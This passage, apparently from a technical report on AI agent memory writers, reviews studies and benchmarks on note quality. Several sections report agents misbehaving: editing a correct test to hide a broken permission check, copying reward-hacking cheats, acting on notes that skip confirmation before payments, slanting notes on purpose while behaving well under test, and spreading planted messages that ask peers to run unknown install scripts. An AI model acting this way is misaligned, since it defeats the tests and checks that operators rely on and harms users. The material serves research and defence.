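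The researchers then loaded the notes about confirmation into new sessions where the stakes were much higher, such as one involving a large payment to an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a needed check less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the set of tasks.

### Which of these need intent

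The models in these experiments softened a complaint or widened a permission while doing ordinary work, and nobody had asked them to mislead. A writer with a hidden aim could use the same four methods, and a reader could rarely tell from a single note whether its writer had such an aim.

Intent becomes the more likely explanation when a note contains an aim that nobody expressed in the session, or when omissions repeatedly occur where the operator's checks are weakest. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that agents prompted to hold misaligned goals sometimes left those goals in memory, and that later agents without such prompts sometimes acted on them.

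An ordinary bias should appear at a fairly steady rate across routine sessions, so an operator can measure it with enough transcripts. Deliberate slanting is harder to detect by testing, because the writer can limit it to sessions relevant to its goals and may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

### Why a shared disposition is worse than a different fault

A separate writer has a chance to correct the assistant's mistakes, because it did not make them and reads the session afterwards. It loses much of that advantage if it shares the assistant's dispositions.

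Suppose each note misjudges the quality of the assistant's work by $b + \varepsilon_i$, where $b$ is a slant common to all the notes and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The reader averages $n$ notes and adds a slant of its own, $c$. The expected squared error of its judgement is then

$$(b + c)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

A careless writer has a large $\sigma^2$, which matters less as notes accumulate, but the writer's and reader's slants don't shrink however many notes there are. If the reader and the writer each overrate the assistant by 10 points out of 100, the result is 20 points too high. If the writer has no slant, the result is 10 points too high, and if the writer underrates the assistant by 10 points, the two errors cancel.

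Real errors won't cancel so neatly, and a harsh writer can also do harm. Liang and colleagues had users complain that lenient feedback had let errors through. Opus 4.7 wrote notes about those conversations, and in later sessions the notes led it to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A writer whose fault differs from the assistant's is useful mainly because the two will disagree, which gives the operator something to investigate. Two models with the same fault will tend to agree, much as a model tends to approve of its own output when reviewing it.

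Liang and colleagues also measured what happens when one model makes the same kind of error twice. Some of their agents received the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, so the error could occur only in reading. In the tests about confirmation, transcripts alone raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Notes usually raised it further. The model had interpreted the user's words too broadly when writing the note, and then did the same with the note when acting on it.

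The effect was much larger in a task involving software safeguards. The agents first spent several sessions correctly updating tests that had gone out of date. They then encountered a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a faulty permission check. With its own notes, Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82.3% of runs, compared with 0.8% when it had the transcripts and 3.2% when it had no memory. Each model read only its own notes, so the experiment can't show whether another writer would have done better, and an unrelated model might overgeneralize just as badly.

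### Ideas that agents pass on

A slanted note does harm only if a later session acts on it. Researchers can test how readily agents take up ideas from text by deliberately trying to spread some. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents that adopt them to pass them on. Over several generations, the researchers had a language model write and revise prompts carrying such ideas, and kept the versions that spread best.

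In the first setting, six agents worked on a coding project for 30 turns each. One had a prompt promoting an idea and could only send messages, while the other five had ordinary instructions and a private memory file. The ideas ranged from whale welfare to the supremacy of AI over humans. At the end, the five received a warning that their context was about to disappear and could write down what mattered to them. A judge model scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones, but DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were not.

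In the second setting, agents met in pairs for ten turns each and then lost everything except their files. The software loaded one of those files into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. The researchers tried messages that asked for an action, from saving a text file that promoted a cryptocurrency to running an install script from an unknown source. The first agent passed its message on in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved the message in the automatically loaded file, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. The agents that had saved it elsewhere usually failed to pass it on because they never brought it up. An operator should therefore worry most about the notes that every session loads.

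Ideas tended to weaken as agents retold them in their own words. An argument for American dominance, for example, became remarks about depending on Linux infrastructure. The ideas that lasted were mostly those that required exact copying. A memory writer that summarizes may therefore weaken a foreign idea over several rounds, though it could also preserve the part that readers find easiest to accept.

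Agents with a coding task spread the messages less than idle ones, mostly because they lost track of them while working on their project files. Agents whose instructions left their role undefined were more susceptible.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas worked much better and stopped the action messages completely. The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by revising the messages for 15 more generations. None of the more than 150 versions they tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 spread past the first new agent. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message from its own file.

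A warning like this is easy to add to a memory writer's prompt, but it would probably do little about the notes from Singapore. It works because a self-spreading idea has to include a request to be copied, and a note that plays down a complaint includes no such request. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the current threat from self-spreading ideas limited. They searched posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start an idea spreading but no clear case of one continuing to spread from agent to agent.

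### Cheating that looks approved

Operators are more likely to meet an agent that cuts corners than one that preaches. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), coding agents worked on problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but an honest agent could fail it or report it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

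Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, including the faulty test. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the light model that Codex reportedly requests for extracting memories.

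In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but only 68% did so when they also read that an audit had reversed the decision. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. So even an accurate note can spread bad behaviour if it explains how a cheat worked, and a writer that shares the assistant's tolerance for shortcuts might also describe the cheat as an approved method.

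Vaid also tested written notes directly and found a much weaker effect. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

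This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that notes were often more harmful than transcripts. One possible explanation is that their agents recorded a general procedure, such as updating a test whenever it disagreed with the code, which a later session could apply anywhere, whereas the notes in Vaid's experiment dealt mostly with the problem just finished. If so, it matters a great deal whether a writer records an event or a rule.

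The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but cheating also began without a planted example. In teams told that passing code would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

### Risk that grows with ordinary use

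Memory can make an assistant less safe even when nobody has planted anything in it and the writer has no particular slant. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight memory designs in a study of office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, using about 4,000 invented messages for each, along with real mailboxes from the energy company Enron.

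Simply counting unsafe answers over time would not have worked, because the incoming messages change too. Enron's emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse, and violations rose even for an assistant without memory. The researchers therefore built the memory from the first $\ell$ messages, froze it, and put the same 40 requests to the assistant each time, with and without the memory. For a memory design $a$ and a request $x$, they set $U_a(x,\ell) = 1$ if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to what the assistant had retrieved. Otherwise $U_a$ was 0. The rate of violations caused by memory is the average over the set of requests $\mathcal{T}$:

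$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U_a(x,\ell).$$

For most designs, the violation rate rose as memory grew. On the invented messages, designs that kept notes for a long time and searched them broadly reached about 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These figures come from a stress test, for which the researchers picked requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as memory grew. Most of the increase remained after the researchers shuffled the messages, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order.

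Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved original text. In one case, the summarizer read two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance and the other offering a colleague £25,000. It wrote that European staff would receive between £15,000 and £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. The summarizer's error came from generalizing from two cases, which is part of its job, and not from any motive.

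The researchers also tested coding agents, giving them up to 20,000 tokens of harmless history before asking them to repeat a routine task that could expose passwords or keys. The rate of exposure rose with the amount of history in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. The rate rose most for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models tested, and least for Opus 4.6.

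If unsafe answers increase after an operator switches to a stronger writer, the cause may be the writer's dispositions or simply a larger memory. Running the same requests without memory, and again with notes from another writer, would help separate the two explanations.

### Reasons for doubt

A fair objection is that the researchers introduced most of the worst behaviour themselves. Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote the idea into the first agent's prompt, Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that current safety-trained models do not generally pursue the goals they studied. These experiments show what could happen if a writer had a bad aim, but they provide little evidence of how often writers have one.

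The more natural experiments mostly found ordinary bias, which small models can have too. In tests by Mao and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol failed in 13% to 15% of follow-up chats, depending on the framework, while the three smallest models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, failed in 44% to 68%. Size alone does not explain the gap, since GPT-5.5, a strong model one generation older, failed in 53% and 71%. Still, an operator mainly worried about flattery might do better with a recent strong writer than with a small one that is too weak to scheme.

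No published study appears to have compared a trusted and an untrusted writer on ordinary sessions and measured which dispositions reach the reader, either. The closest experiments are writer swaps, which change the memory writer and keep retrieval, the reader and the scoring the same. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), a Qwen model lost 13.3 points of accuracy when it used a Llama model's notes instead of its own. That experiment, like the one in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, scored whether answers were correct, so a writer could do well on both and still leave out every complaint about the assistant.

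The comparison is worth making even if the capable model has only ordinary biases, because the overbroad notes in *The Memory Trap* came from strong models that nobody had prompted to misbehave. An operator could adapt that experiment by having the assistant and an unrelated small model write notes on the same sessions, then giving both sets to the same reader. If the reader skips fewer checks when using the small model's notes, that is direct evidence for using a separate writer. If the rates are about the same, the small model's independence has not helped with this fault, and the operator should look for a way to get either writer to record the limits of a permission.

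## Measuring how much a smaller writer loses

Swapping the writer can also show how much competence an operator gives up by choosing the smaller model. Changing only the writer is hard, because several other components of the memory software can change along with it.

### Running a writer swap

Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, a study from Tencent, set rules for keeping those components fixed. An operator could apply them as follows:

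1. Choose past sessions and write questions about them, with reference answers, before either model has written any notes. Include facts that changed from one session to another.
2. Start each writer with an empty store and give it the sessions in order, so that it has to build on its own earlier notes.
3. Use the same version of the memory software, the same prompts and the same retrieval settings. If the software calls a model for other jobs, such as ranking search results, keep that model the same too.
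4. Have one reader answer every question from each store, and one judge score the answers against the references.
5. Compare the results question by question.

The empty store matters because a writer that inherited good notes would get credit for another model's work. Step 3 is easy to get wrong because memory software often has a single setting that changes the model for every job.

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. It tested Mem0, an open-source memory framework in which a model extracts short facts from a conversation, on 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation. Mem0 scored 78% with GPT-4o-mini, an old small model, as both writer and reader, and 95% with Claude Opus 5.5 in both roles. When Opus 5.5 read notes written by GPT-4o-mini, it scored 84%, so the better notes accounted for 11 of the 17 points and the better reader for the other 6. Upgrading the writer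 first gives the same split, because GPT-4o-mini scored 89% from Opus 5.5's notes.

Comparing question by question also shows how far to trust the result. Let $n$ be the number of questions, $b$ the number that the reader gets right only with the large model's notes, and $c$ the number it gets right only with the small model's. The difference in accuracy and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

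Suppose the travel company asks 200 questions, with $b=24$ and $c=12$. The small writer is 6 points behind, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 12 points. If the two sets of notes kept leading to different results at this rate, the company would need about 800 questions to detect a gap of 3 points. It would need more in practice, since several questions often depend on the same note.

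### Counting what the notes lost

Answer scores don't show what went wrong in the notes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, therefore checked the stored entries themselves. Their benchmark consists of long invented conversations between 20 users and an assistant, with labels for what a memory system should store or change after each session. If $N$ is the number of stored facts that should have changed, then

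$$\text{updating accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N}, \qquad \text{omission rate} = \frac{N_{\text{missed}}}{N}.$$

Chen and colleagues call the second measure the hallucination rate. Suppose 40 details about the travel company's customers change in a year, such as a vegetarian starting to eat fish or a customer switching to a different airport. If the writer updates 26 of these correctly, gets 2 wrong and misses 12, its accuracy is 65%, its error rate is 5% and its omission rate is 30%. The omissions matter because the assistant will keep using the old details.

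Omissions were far more common than errors in the six memory systems that Chen and colleagues tested. On the shorter version of the benchmark, the systems missed between 37% and 94% of updates and got about 1% or fewer wrong. The low error rate isn't very reassuring, because a system that rarely attempts an update has few chances to make a wrong one. In many cases the system had never stored the original fact, so it had nothing to update.

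Retrieval can also affect these numbers. For each expected update, the judge saw only the ten stored entries that the system's own search returned, so a correct entry that the search missed would count as an omission. The six systems also differ in many ways besides their writers, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

For a note on a single session, two simpler measures are useful:

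$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements the session supports}}{\text{statements in the note}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts the note keeps}}{\text{key facts in the session}}.$$

The Singapore conversation had four key facts: the diet, the trip, the air conditioning and the rule about expensive rooms. Suppose a small model writes this:

> Vegetarian. Work trip to Singapore, July 2026. Prefers hotels under $200.

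The session supports two of the three statements, so faithfulness is 67%. The note keeps two of the four key facts, so completeness is 50%. Deleting the sentence about hotels would raise faithfulness to 100% and leave completeness at 50%. A writer can therefore score well on faithfulness by writing very little, and an operator who measures only faithfulness may choose one that omits more key facts.

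A writer can also get a high completeness score by storing nearly everything, so an operator should measure both how many facts it captures and how many false details it ignores. In HaluMem, the assistant sometimes mentions a false detail that the user never confirms. The memory framework MemOS stored almost 72,000 entries and captured 74% of the facts it should have, but ignored only 45% of the false details. Memobase, another framework, captured 15% of the facts and ignored 81% of the false details.

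### Separating writing losses from retrieval losses

When the assistant forgets the price rule, the writer may have dropped it or the search may have failed to find it. Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, separate these causes by having the same reader answer each question from four different inputs:

- the most recent 32,000 tokens of the conversation history, with no memory system
- only the original passages that contain the answer
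- the entire memory store
- the entries that retrieval selects from the store.

The first input is a baseline. The other three give the two losses. Write $\phi$ for the reader's score:

$$\Delta_{\text{write}} = \phi(\text{evidence}) - \phi(\text{whole store}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{retrieval}} = \phi(\text{whole store}) - \phi(\text{retrieved entries}).$$

Yu and colleagues used the 500 questions of LongMemEval, a benchmark of long multi-session conversations. GPT-5.2 compressed each conversation from about 121,000 tokens into a memory store of 5,000, and three readers answered the questions. On average they scored 0.53 with the original evidence, 0.44 with the whole store and 0.38 with the retrieved entries, so writing lost 0.09 and retrieval lost another 0.06. Scores were low even with the original evidence, partly because an answer counted only if it contained the exact wording of the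 reference answer.

The balance depended heavily on how much the writer could keep. The writing loss was 0.21 with a limit of 2,000 tokens, but fell to 0.02 with a limit of 20,000, where retrieval became the larger problem. An operator comparing two writers should use the storage limit planned for production, because a high limit could hide that a small model chooses poorly what to keep.

Yu and colleagues tested the method by damaging the system. Deleting a quarter or half of the stored entries increased the writing loss, and replacing good search results with poor ones increased the retrieval loss. They still treat the writing loss as an upper limit, since a confusing format can make a reader fail even when the notes contain the fact.

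To test a writer swap, the operator would give the reader each writer's whole store, and then only the entries retrieved from it. If the reader does worse with the small writer's whole store, the small writer probably dropped facts or worded them badly. If the reader does worse only with the retrieved entries, the small writer probably kept the facts in a form that is hard to find. For example, a search for hotel prices might miss a note that says "she mentioned a limit on rooms."

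*MEMAUDIT* removes the reader from the comparison altogether. For each set of sessions, it fixes a list of possible notes, what each would cost to store, and which facts future questions will need. A solver then finds the best store that fits the budget. If $F$ is the weighted total of needed facts that a store covers, the writer's score is

$$\rho = \frac{F(\text{the writer's store})}{F(\text{the best store within the budget})}.$$

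A second note about the same fact adds nothing if the first already covers it fully. If a user was vegetarian and now eats fish, the list includes the old fact, the new fact, a note that the old fact no longer holds, and a longer note that combines them. The new fact alone might be enough to answer a question about dinner, but not one about whether her diet had changed.

*MEMAUDIT* can also separate failure to record a fact from failure to prioritise it. It used a simple rule for picking out important entries to cut what Mem0 had written for 87 examples to a budget of about 100 words. The selected entries scored 0.43. The best possible selection would have scored 0.89, so Mem0 had recorded most of what mattered. Mem0 doesn't normally work to such a budget, so the low score partly reflects the selection rule. An operator using *MEMAUDIT* would also have to label the needed facts and possible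 notes, which is more work than supplying the four inputs for *WhenLoss*.

### What size and reasoning change

The broadest comparison between small and large models comes from conversation summaries. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on summarizing 1,800 conversations, from short customer-service chats to long meetings. It measured completeness against a list of key facts that a model generated and people partly reviewed. It measured faithfulness by having another model split each summary into single facts and check them against the conversation.

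Several of the models came in two versions, one that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. The averages, in percent, were:

| Model | Completeness, no reasoning | Completeness, reasoning | Faithfulness, no reasoning | Faithfulness, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 | 56.8 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 | 60.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
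| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 96.2 | 95.7 |

Reasoning made every summary more complete and slightly less faithful. Summaries from Qwen3-14B with reasoning were as complete as those from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 without it, but they contained somewhat more unsupported facts. An operator with a small writer should therefore test it with reasoning on and check the extra material for unsupported facts.

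Newer small models can also beat older large ones. GPT-5-mini kept 73.7% of key facts, compared with 60.1% for the larger but older GPT-4.1, and was slightly more faithful.

The weakest small models lost the most information in long conversations. GPT-4.1-nano kept 57% of key facts from everyday chats but only 21% from meetings, while GPT-5 kept about 81% from both. An operator who tests a small writer only on short sessions could badly underestimate how much it loses.

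These figures don't transfer directly to memory writing. The prompt was "Summarize the above conversation", with no length limit and no mention of future use, so a model could score higher on completeness partly by writing more. The models are also no longer current.

Small models did much worse in an earlier study, *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words in summaries by four small models. On two sets of news articles, Llama 3.2 1B wrote an unfaithful summary 64% and 70% of the time, compared with 17% and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. On short chat conversations, the rates were 83% for the 1B model and 30% for the 8B model. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because a small model sold in late 2026 may be both larger and much better trained than Llama 3.2 1B.

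The two studies also count errors differently. Huang and colleagues counted a whole summary as unfaithful if any part of it was, while Zhou and colleagues counted individual facts. A per-fact faithfulness score of 95% can still mean that many notes contain a mistake. If errors are independent, a note with ten facts has a $1-0.95^{10}$ chance of containing at least one, or about 40%.

Tests of actual memory writing suggest that using a larger model mainly reduces omissions. *DeltaMem* (2026) ran the same memory manager, without any special training, on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and on GPT-4o. On HaluMem, they missed 73.8%, 67.4% and 64.1% of updates, and each got 0.8% wrong. The accuracy of the final answers barely differed, at 60.1%, 62.5% and 60.9%. Even GPT-4o missed most updates, so a larger model did not fix the system's other problems.

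Peng's comparison includes a much stronger writer, and the differences are larger. With Opus 5.5 as the reader, Mem0 scored 84% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes, 81% when GPT-6 Luna, a newer light model, wrote them, and 95% when Opus 5.5 wrote its own. Luna's notes were no better than GPT-4o-mini's, though a 3-point difference on 152 questions could easily be chance. The gap was wider with Zep, a framework that stores facts as a graph. Opus 5.5 scored 45% from GPT-4o-mini's graph, 55% from Luna's and 87% from its own. Luna recorded 128 facts and Opus 5.5 recorded 195.

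At list prices, building the Mem0 store cost $0.45 with Luna and $25.88 with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also scored 95% when it read the whole conversation, so its notes did not improve accuracy on a history this short. Peng ran each test once, on one conversation.

Using a weaker writer seems to lower the reader's accuracy less when the reader can go back to the original conversation. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, every note links to its source messages, which the reader can open. Switching among the three light writers changed a reader's score by at most 3.1 points, and by less than 2 points for three of the four readers. In a related test with GPT-6 Luna as the reader, blocking access to the original messages reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 80.3%, while blocking the organised notes reduced it only to 86.0%. Links can help the reader recover details the writer left out, but the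 study doesn't test whether they would let a light writer match a large one.

### Training a small model to write memory

Most of the models in these comparisons were general-purpose models prompted to summarize or store facts. Fei and colleagues instead trained a small model, Hy-Memory-30B-A3B, specifically to write memory. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so running it takes fairly little compute.

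The writers were tested in four harnesses, the software that supplies a writer's prompts and stores and retrieves its notes. The model had been trained with three of them, Mem0, MemOS and Tencent's own Hy-Memory, but not with the fourth, EverMemOS. A writer's score in each harness is its average across six benchmarks: LoCoMo, LongMemEval, PersonaMem-v2, and tests on travel, shopping and questions about code repositories.

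| Memory writer | Average | EverMemOS | MemOS | Hy-Memory | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Memory-30B-A3B (trained) | 55.49 | 56.89 | 50.51 | 60.55 | 54.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.62 | 54.04 | 50.50 | 60.53 | 53.43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.64 | 55.47 | 49.17 | 60.20 | 49.73 |
| Hy3 (Tencent's flagship) | 51.63 | 52.30 | 50.19 | 58.06 | 45.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.37 | 50.75 | 47.36 | 55.87 | 47.51 |
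| Hy3-A3B Base (before training) | 47.66 | 50.98 | 49.05 | 50.39 | 40.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.37 | 46.57 | 45.44 | 45.67 | 39.81 |

Before training, the small Tencent model was 7 points behind Opus 5 on average. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model of about the same size, was 10 points behind. The gap also depended on the harness. The untrained Tencent model was 13 points behind Opus 5 with Mem0 but less than 2 points behind with MemOS. An operator may therefore be able to reduce a small writer's losses by changing the software around it.

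**Stage 1: learning from a larger model.** Fei and colleagues first used on-policy distillation, with the small model writing notes in the real harness and Hy3 as the teacher. At each position, training reduced

$$\ell = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(v) - \log \pi_T(v)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the small model's probability for token $v$, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's, and the sum covers the 50 tokens that the teacher considered most likely. The loss is large when the small model favours tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely.

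This stage mostly taught the model to use each harness correctly, since an entry in the wrong format is useless even if its content is good. The small model also had to continue from its own imperfect notes, as it would in production. But using the maker's flagship model as the teacher brings the lineage risk described earlier.

The second stage taught the model which notes are useful through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Fei and colleagues divided conversations into chunks of about ten turns. The model processed up to five chunks at a time, making eight attempts from identical copies of the store. For each question about the conversation, the harness retrieved entries, a second model answered from them and a judge model scored the answer. Neither the answering model nor the judge changed during training,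 so a higher reward had to come from better notes.

The reward had four parts:

- **Recall probes** ask about facts that the chunk introduced. They check whether exact names and numbers survived, whether a "not" disappeared, and whether a minor detail got lost beside the main topic. When a fact has changed, they check that the store has both the new version and what it replaced.
- **Traps** ask about material that should not be in the store, such as the assistant's general encouragement. The right answer is that there is no record of it.
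- **Cross-chunk questions** need facts from several parts of the conversation. The judge credits each chunk for the facts from it that reached the answer.
- **A growth penalty** discourages the model from storing everything.

The penalty depends on how many tokens the store gained relative to the length of the chunk. Each harness has a lower limit, below which growth is free, and an upper limit, where the full penalty applies. If $x$ is the position between those limits, from 0 to 1, the penalty is

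$$p = \frac{e^{3x}-1}{e^{3}-1}.$$

Halfway between the limits, $p$ is only about 0.18, so moderate growth costs little and the penalty rises steeply near the end. The total reward for a chunk is

$$s = r + 2q - 0.3p,$$

where $r$ is the average score on probes and traps and $q$ is the average credit from cross-chunk questions. The most a writer can lose for storing too much is 0.3, which it could earn back by raising $q$ by 0.15. The traps are therefore an important second check, because making an irrelevant entry shorter doesn't stop it from failing a trap.

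Training then compared the eight attempts at each chunk. For attempt $i$ at chunk $t$, it used

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{s_{i,t}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. One attempt could therefore get credit for a good note on the first chunk and lose credit for a bad one on the fourth. A single score for the whole conversation would have blurred the two. The attempt with the highest total supplied the starting store for the next group of chunks, including any mistakes in it.

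The training set had 164,576 recall probes, about 60,800 cross-chunk questions and only 8,599 traps. The coding conversations had just 178 traps for more than 5,000 chunks, so the model got little training there in leaving things out. Fei and colleagues filtered the questions automatically and left a random check by people for future work.

The trained model finished almost 4 points ahead of its teacher, so it probably learned more than it could have by imitation. But Fei and colleagues don't report the model's score after the first stage alone, and they didn't test training without the traps or the growth penalty, so it is unclear which part of the training was responsible.

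The probes test whether facts survive, and none of them asks whether a note is fair about the assistant's own work.

### How far training closes the gap

The trained model came first in all four harnesses, but its lead over Opus 5 was 0.02 points with Hy-Memory and 0.01 with MemOS. Fei and colleagues treat those two results as ties. They used a fixed 20% of each benchmark, which for LongMemEval is 100 questions, so one answer can move that score by a point. They report results from only one training run.

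The trained model does clearly worse than Opus 5 on some benchmarks, which the averages don't show. With Mem0, it scored 59.5 on LoCoMo, compared with 69.5 for Opus 5. With MemOS, it scored 73.0 on LongMemEval, compared with 79.4. It made up the difference on other benchmarks, especially travel and code. Its lead of nearly 3 points with EverMemOS, a harness new to it, comes entirely from those two benchmarks. On the other four, Opus 5 was ahead by almost 2 points on average.

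Training also appears to have made the model worse in some cases. With EverMemOS, the untrained model scored 81 on LongMemEval and the trained one scored 76. The difference is about five questions and may be noise, but a better average may not mean better notes for an operator whose assistant mainly has ordinary conversations. Averages can also hide which kinds of content a writer drops, and strong writers drop some kinds too.

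Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found, in *MemReader*, that training helps even smaller models. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained to extract memories, beat a system based on GPT-4o-mini in several settings. Their 4-billion-parameter model can also search old notes to find out what "that project" refers to, hold incomplete information until later, or decide to store nothing. Training penalized it most for ending with an entry that should not have been stored. It was particularly good at updating facts, where HaluMem found so many omissions. But GPT-4o-mini is now a weak standard, so these results are better evidence that training improves small writers than that small writers match the best large ones.

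General small models scored lower than the Opus models as memory writers, but the gap varied a lot. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 10 points behind Opus 5, the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was about 4 behind, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a light model from a larger family, was 1 behind. In Peng's test with Mem0, the two small writers trailed Opus 5.5 by 8 to 15 points, depending on the reader. In the one study that measured this, specialised training closed the gap with Opus 5 on average, but not on every kind of task.

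Few operators could repeat that training, which used 128 GPUs, but Tencent has released the weights of the trained model, Hy-Memory-30B-A3B. The travel company could add it to its writer swap alongside an ordinary small model and the company's strongest model. If the trained model did well, the company would still have to put it through the qualification checklist, because training it to write better made it a different model from the original.

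## Losses that a stronger writer does not always repair

Hy-Memory-30B-A3B and Opus 5 scored almost the same on average, but an average counts a forgotten restaurant and a forgotten spending limit as equal losses. Losing an instruction that was meant to last, or the evidence behind a conclusion, does far more damage than most losses. A more capable writer avoids these two losses in some cases but not others.

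One limit applies to every writer. Without the price rule, the Singapore traveller's note is identical to the note of a customer who never stated such a rule. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, put this formally. If $C$ is the writer and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two different histories, it can happen that

$$H_1 \neq H_2 \quad\text{and}\quad C(H_1) = C(H_2).$$

A reader that has only the note will treat both customers alike, however capable it is. If it books the $240 room without asking, the booking will be wrong for one of them.

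A better writer can choose more carefully which differences to preserve. But it has to choose before anyone knows what later sessions will need, and a short note can't preserve everything. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, give a lower bound on the resulting errors. Let $B$ be the size of the memory in bits, $H(Y \mid Q)$ the uncertainty about the answer $Y$ for a reader that knows the question $Q$ but has no memory, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of possible answers. When the memory is too small for the task, the probability of error is at least

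$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

With 1,024 equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 10 bits, so a memory of 4 bits gives an error rate of at least 50%. The true rate would be much higher, because the bound is loose. The bound is the same however skilled the writer or the reader is.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, show how this looks with real models. They had four frontier models compress a list of invented drug measurements and then answer questions from the result. The figures are the percentage of correct answers at each degree of compression:

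| Model | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 80 | 45 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 |

Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, kept far more than the others under light compression. At 20 times compression, all four lost nearly everything. GPT-5.4 did better at 5 times than at 2 times, which suggests the individual figures are noisy. Invented measurements are close to the worst case for a summary, because no number helps to predict another. Ordinary conversation has much more repetition that a writer can safely remove.

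The argument holds only if the reader can't access the original session. Notes that link to the original records can avoid the problem, although the reader then has to process the recovered text again.

### The evidence behind a conclusion

Suppose a user is buying 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. The total is $46. Somewhere in the session a message wrongly puts the pens at $27, so the assistant arrives at $55, and the memory writer stores this:

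> The total before tax was $55.

In a later session, the user says the figure for the pens looks wrong and asks for a new total. A reader with the prices and quantities could quickly work it out, but the note doesn't include them.

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, built a test from problems like this one:

1. Give a model a problem with a known answer and one false intermediate figure, so that it commits to a wrong answer.
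2. Continue the conversation for up to eight turns that reuse the false figure.
3. Reduce the session to a short note.
4. Open a new session that has only the note, and tell the reader which figure is wrong without supplying the right one.
5. Check the new answer by exact match.

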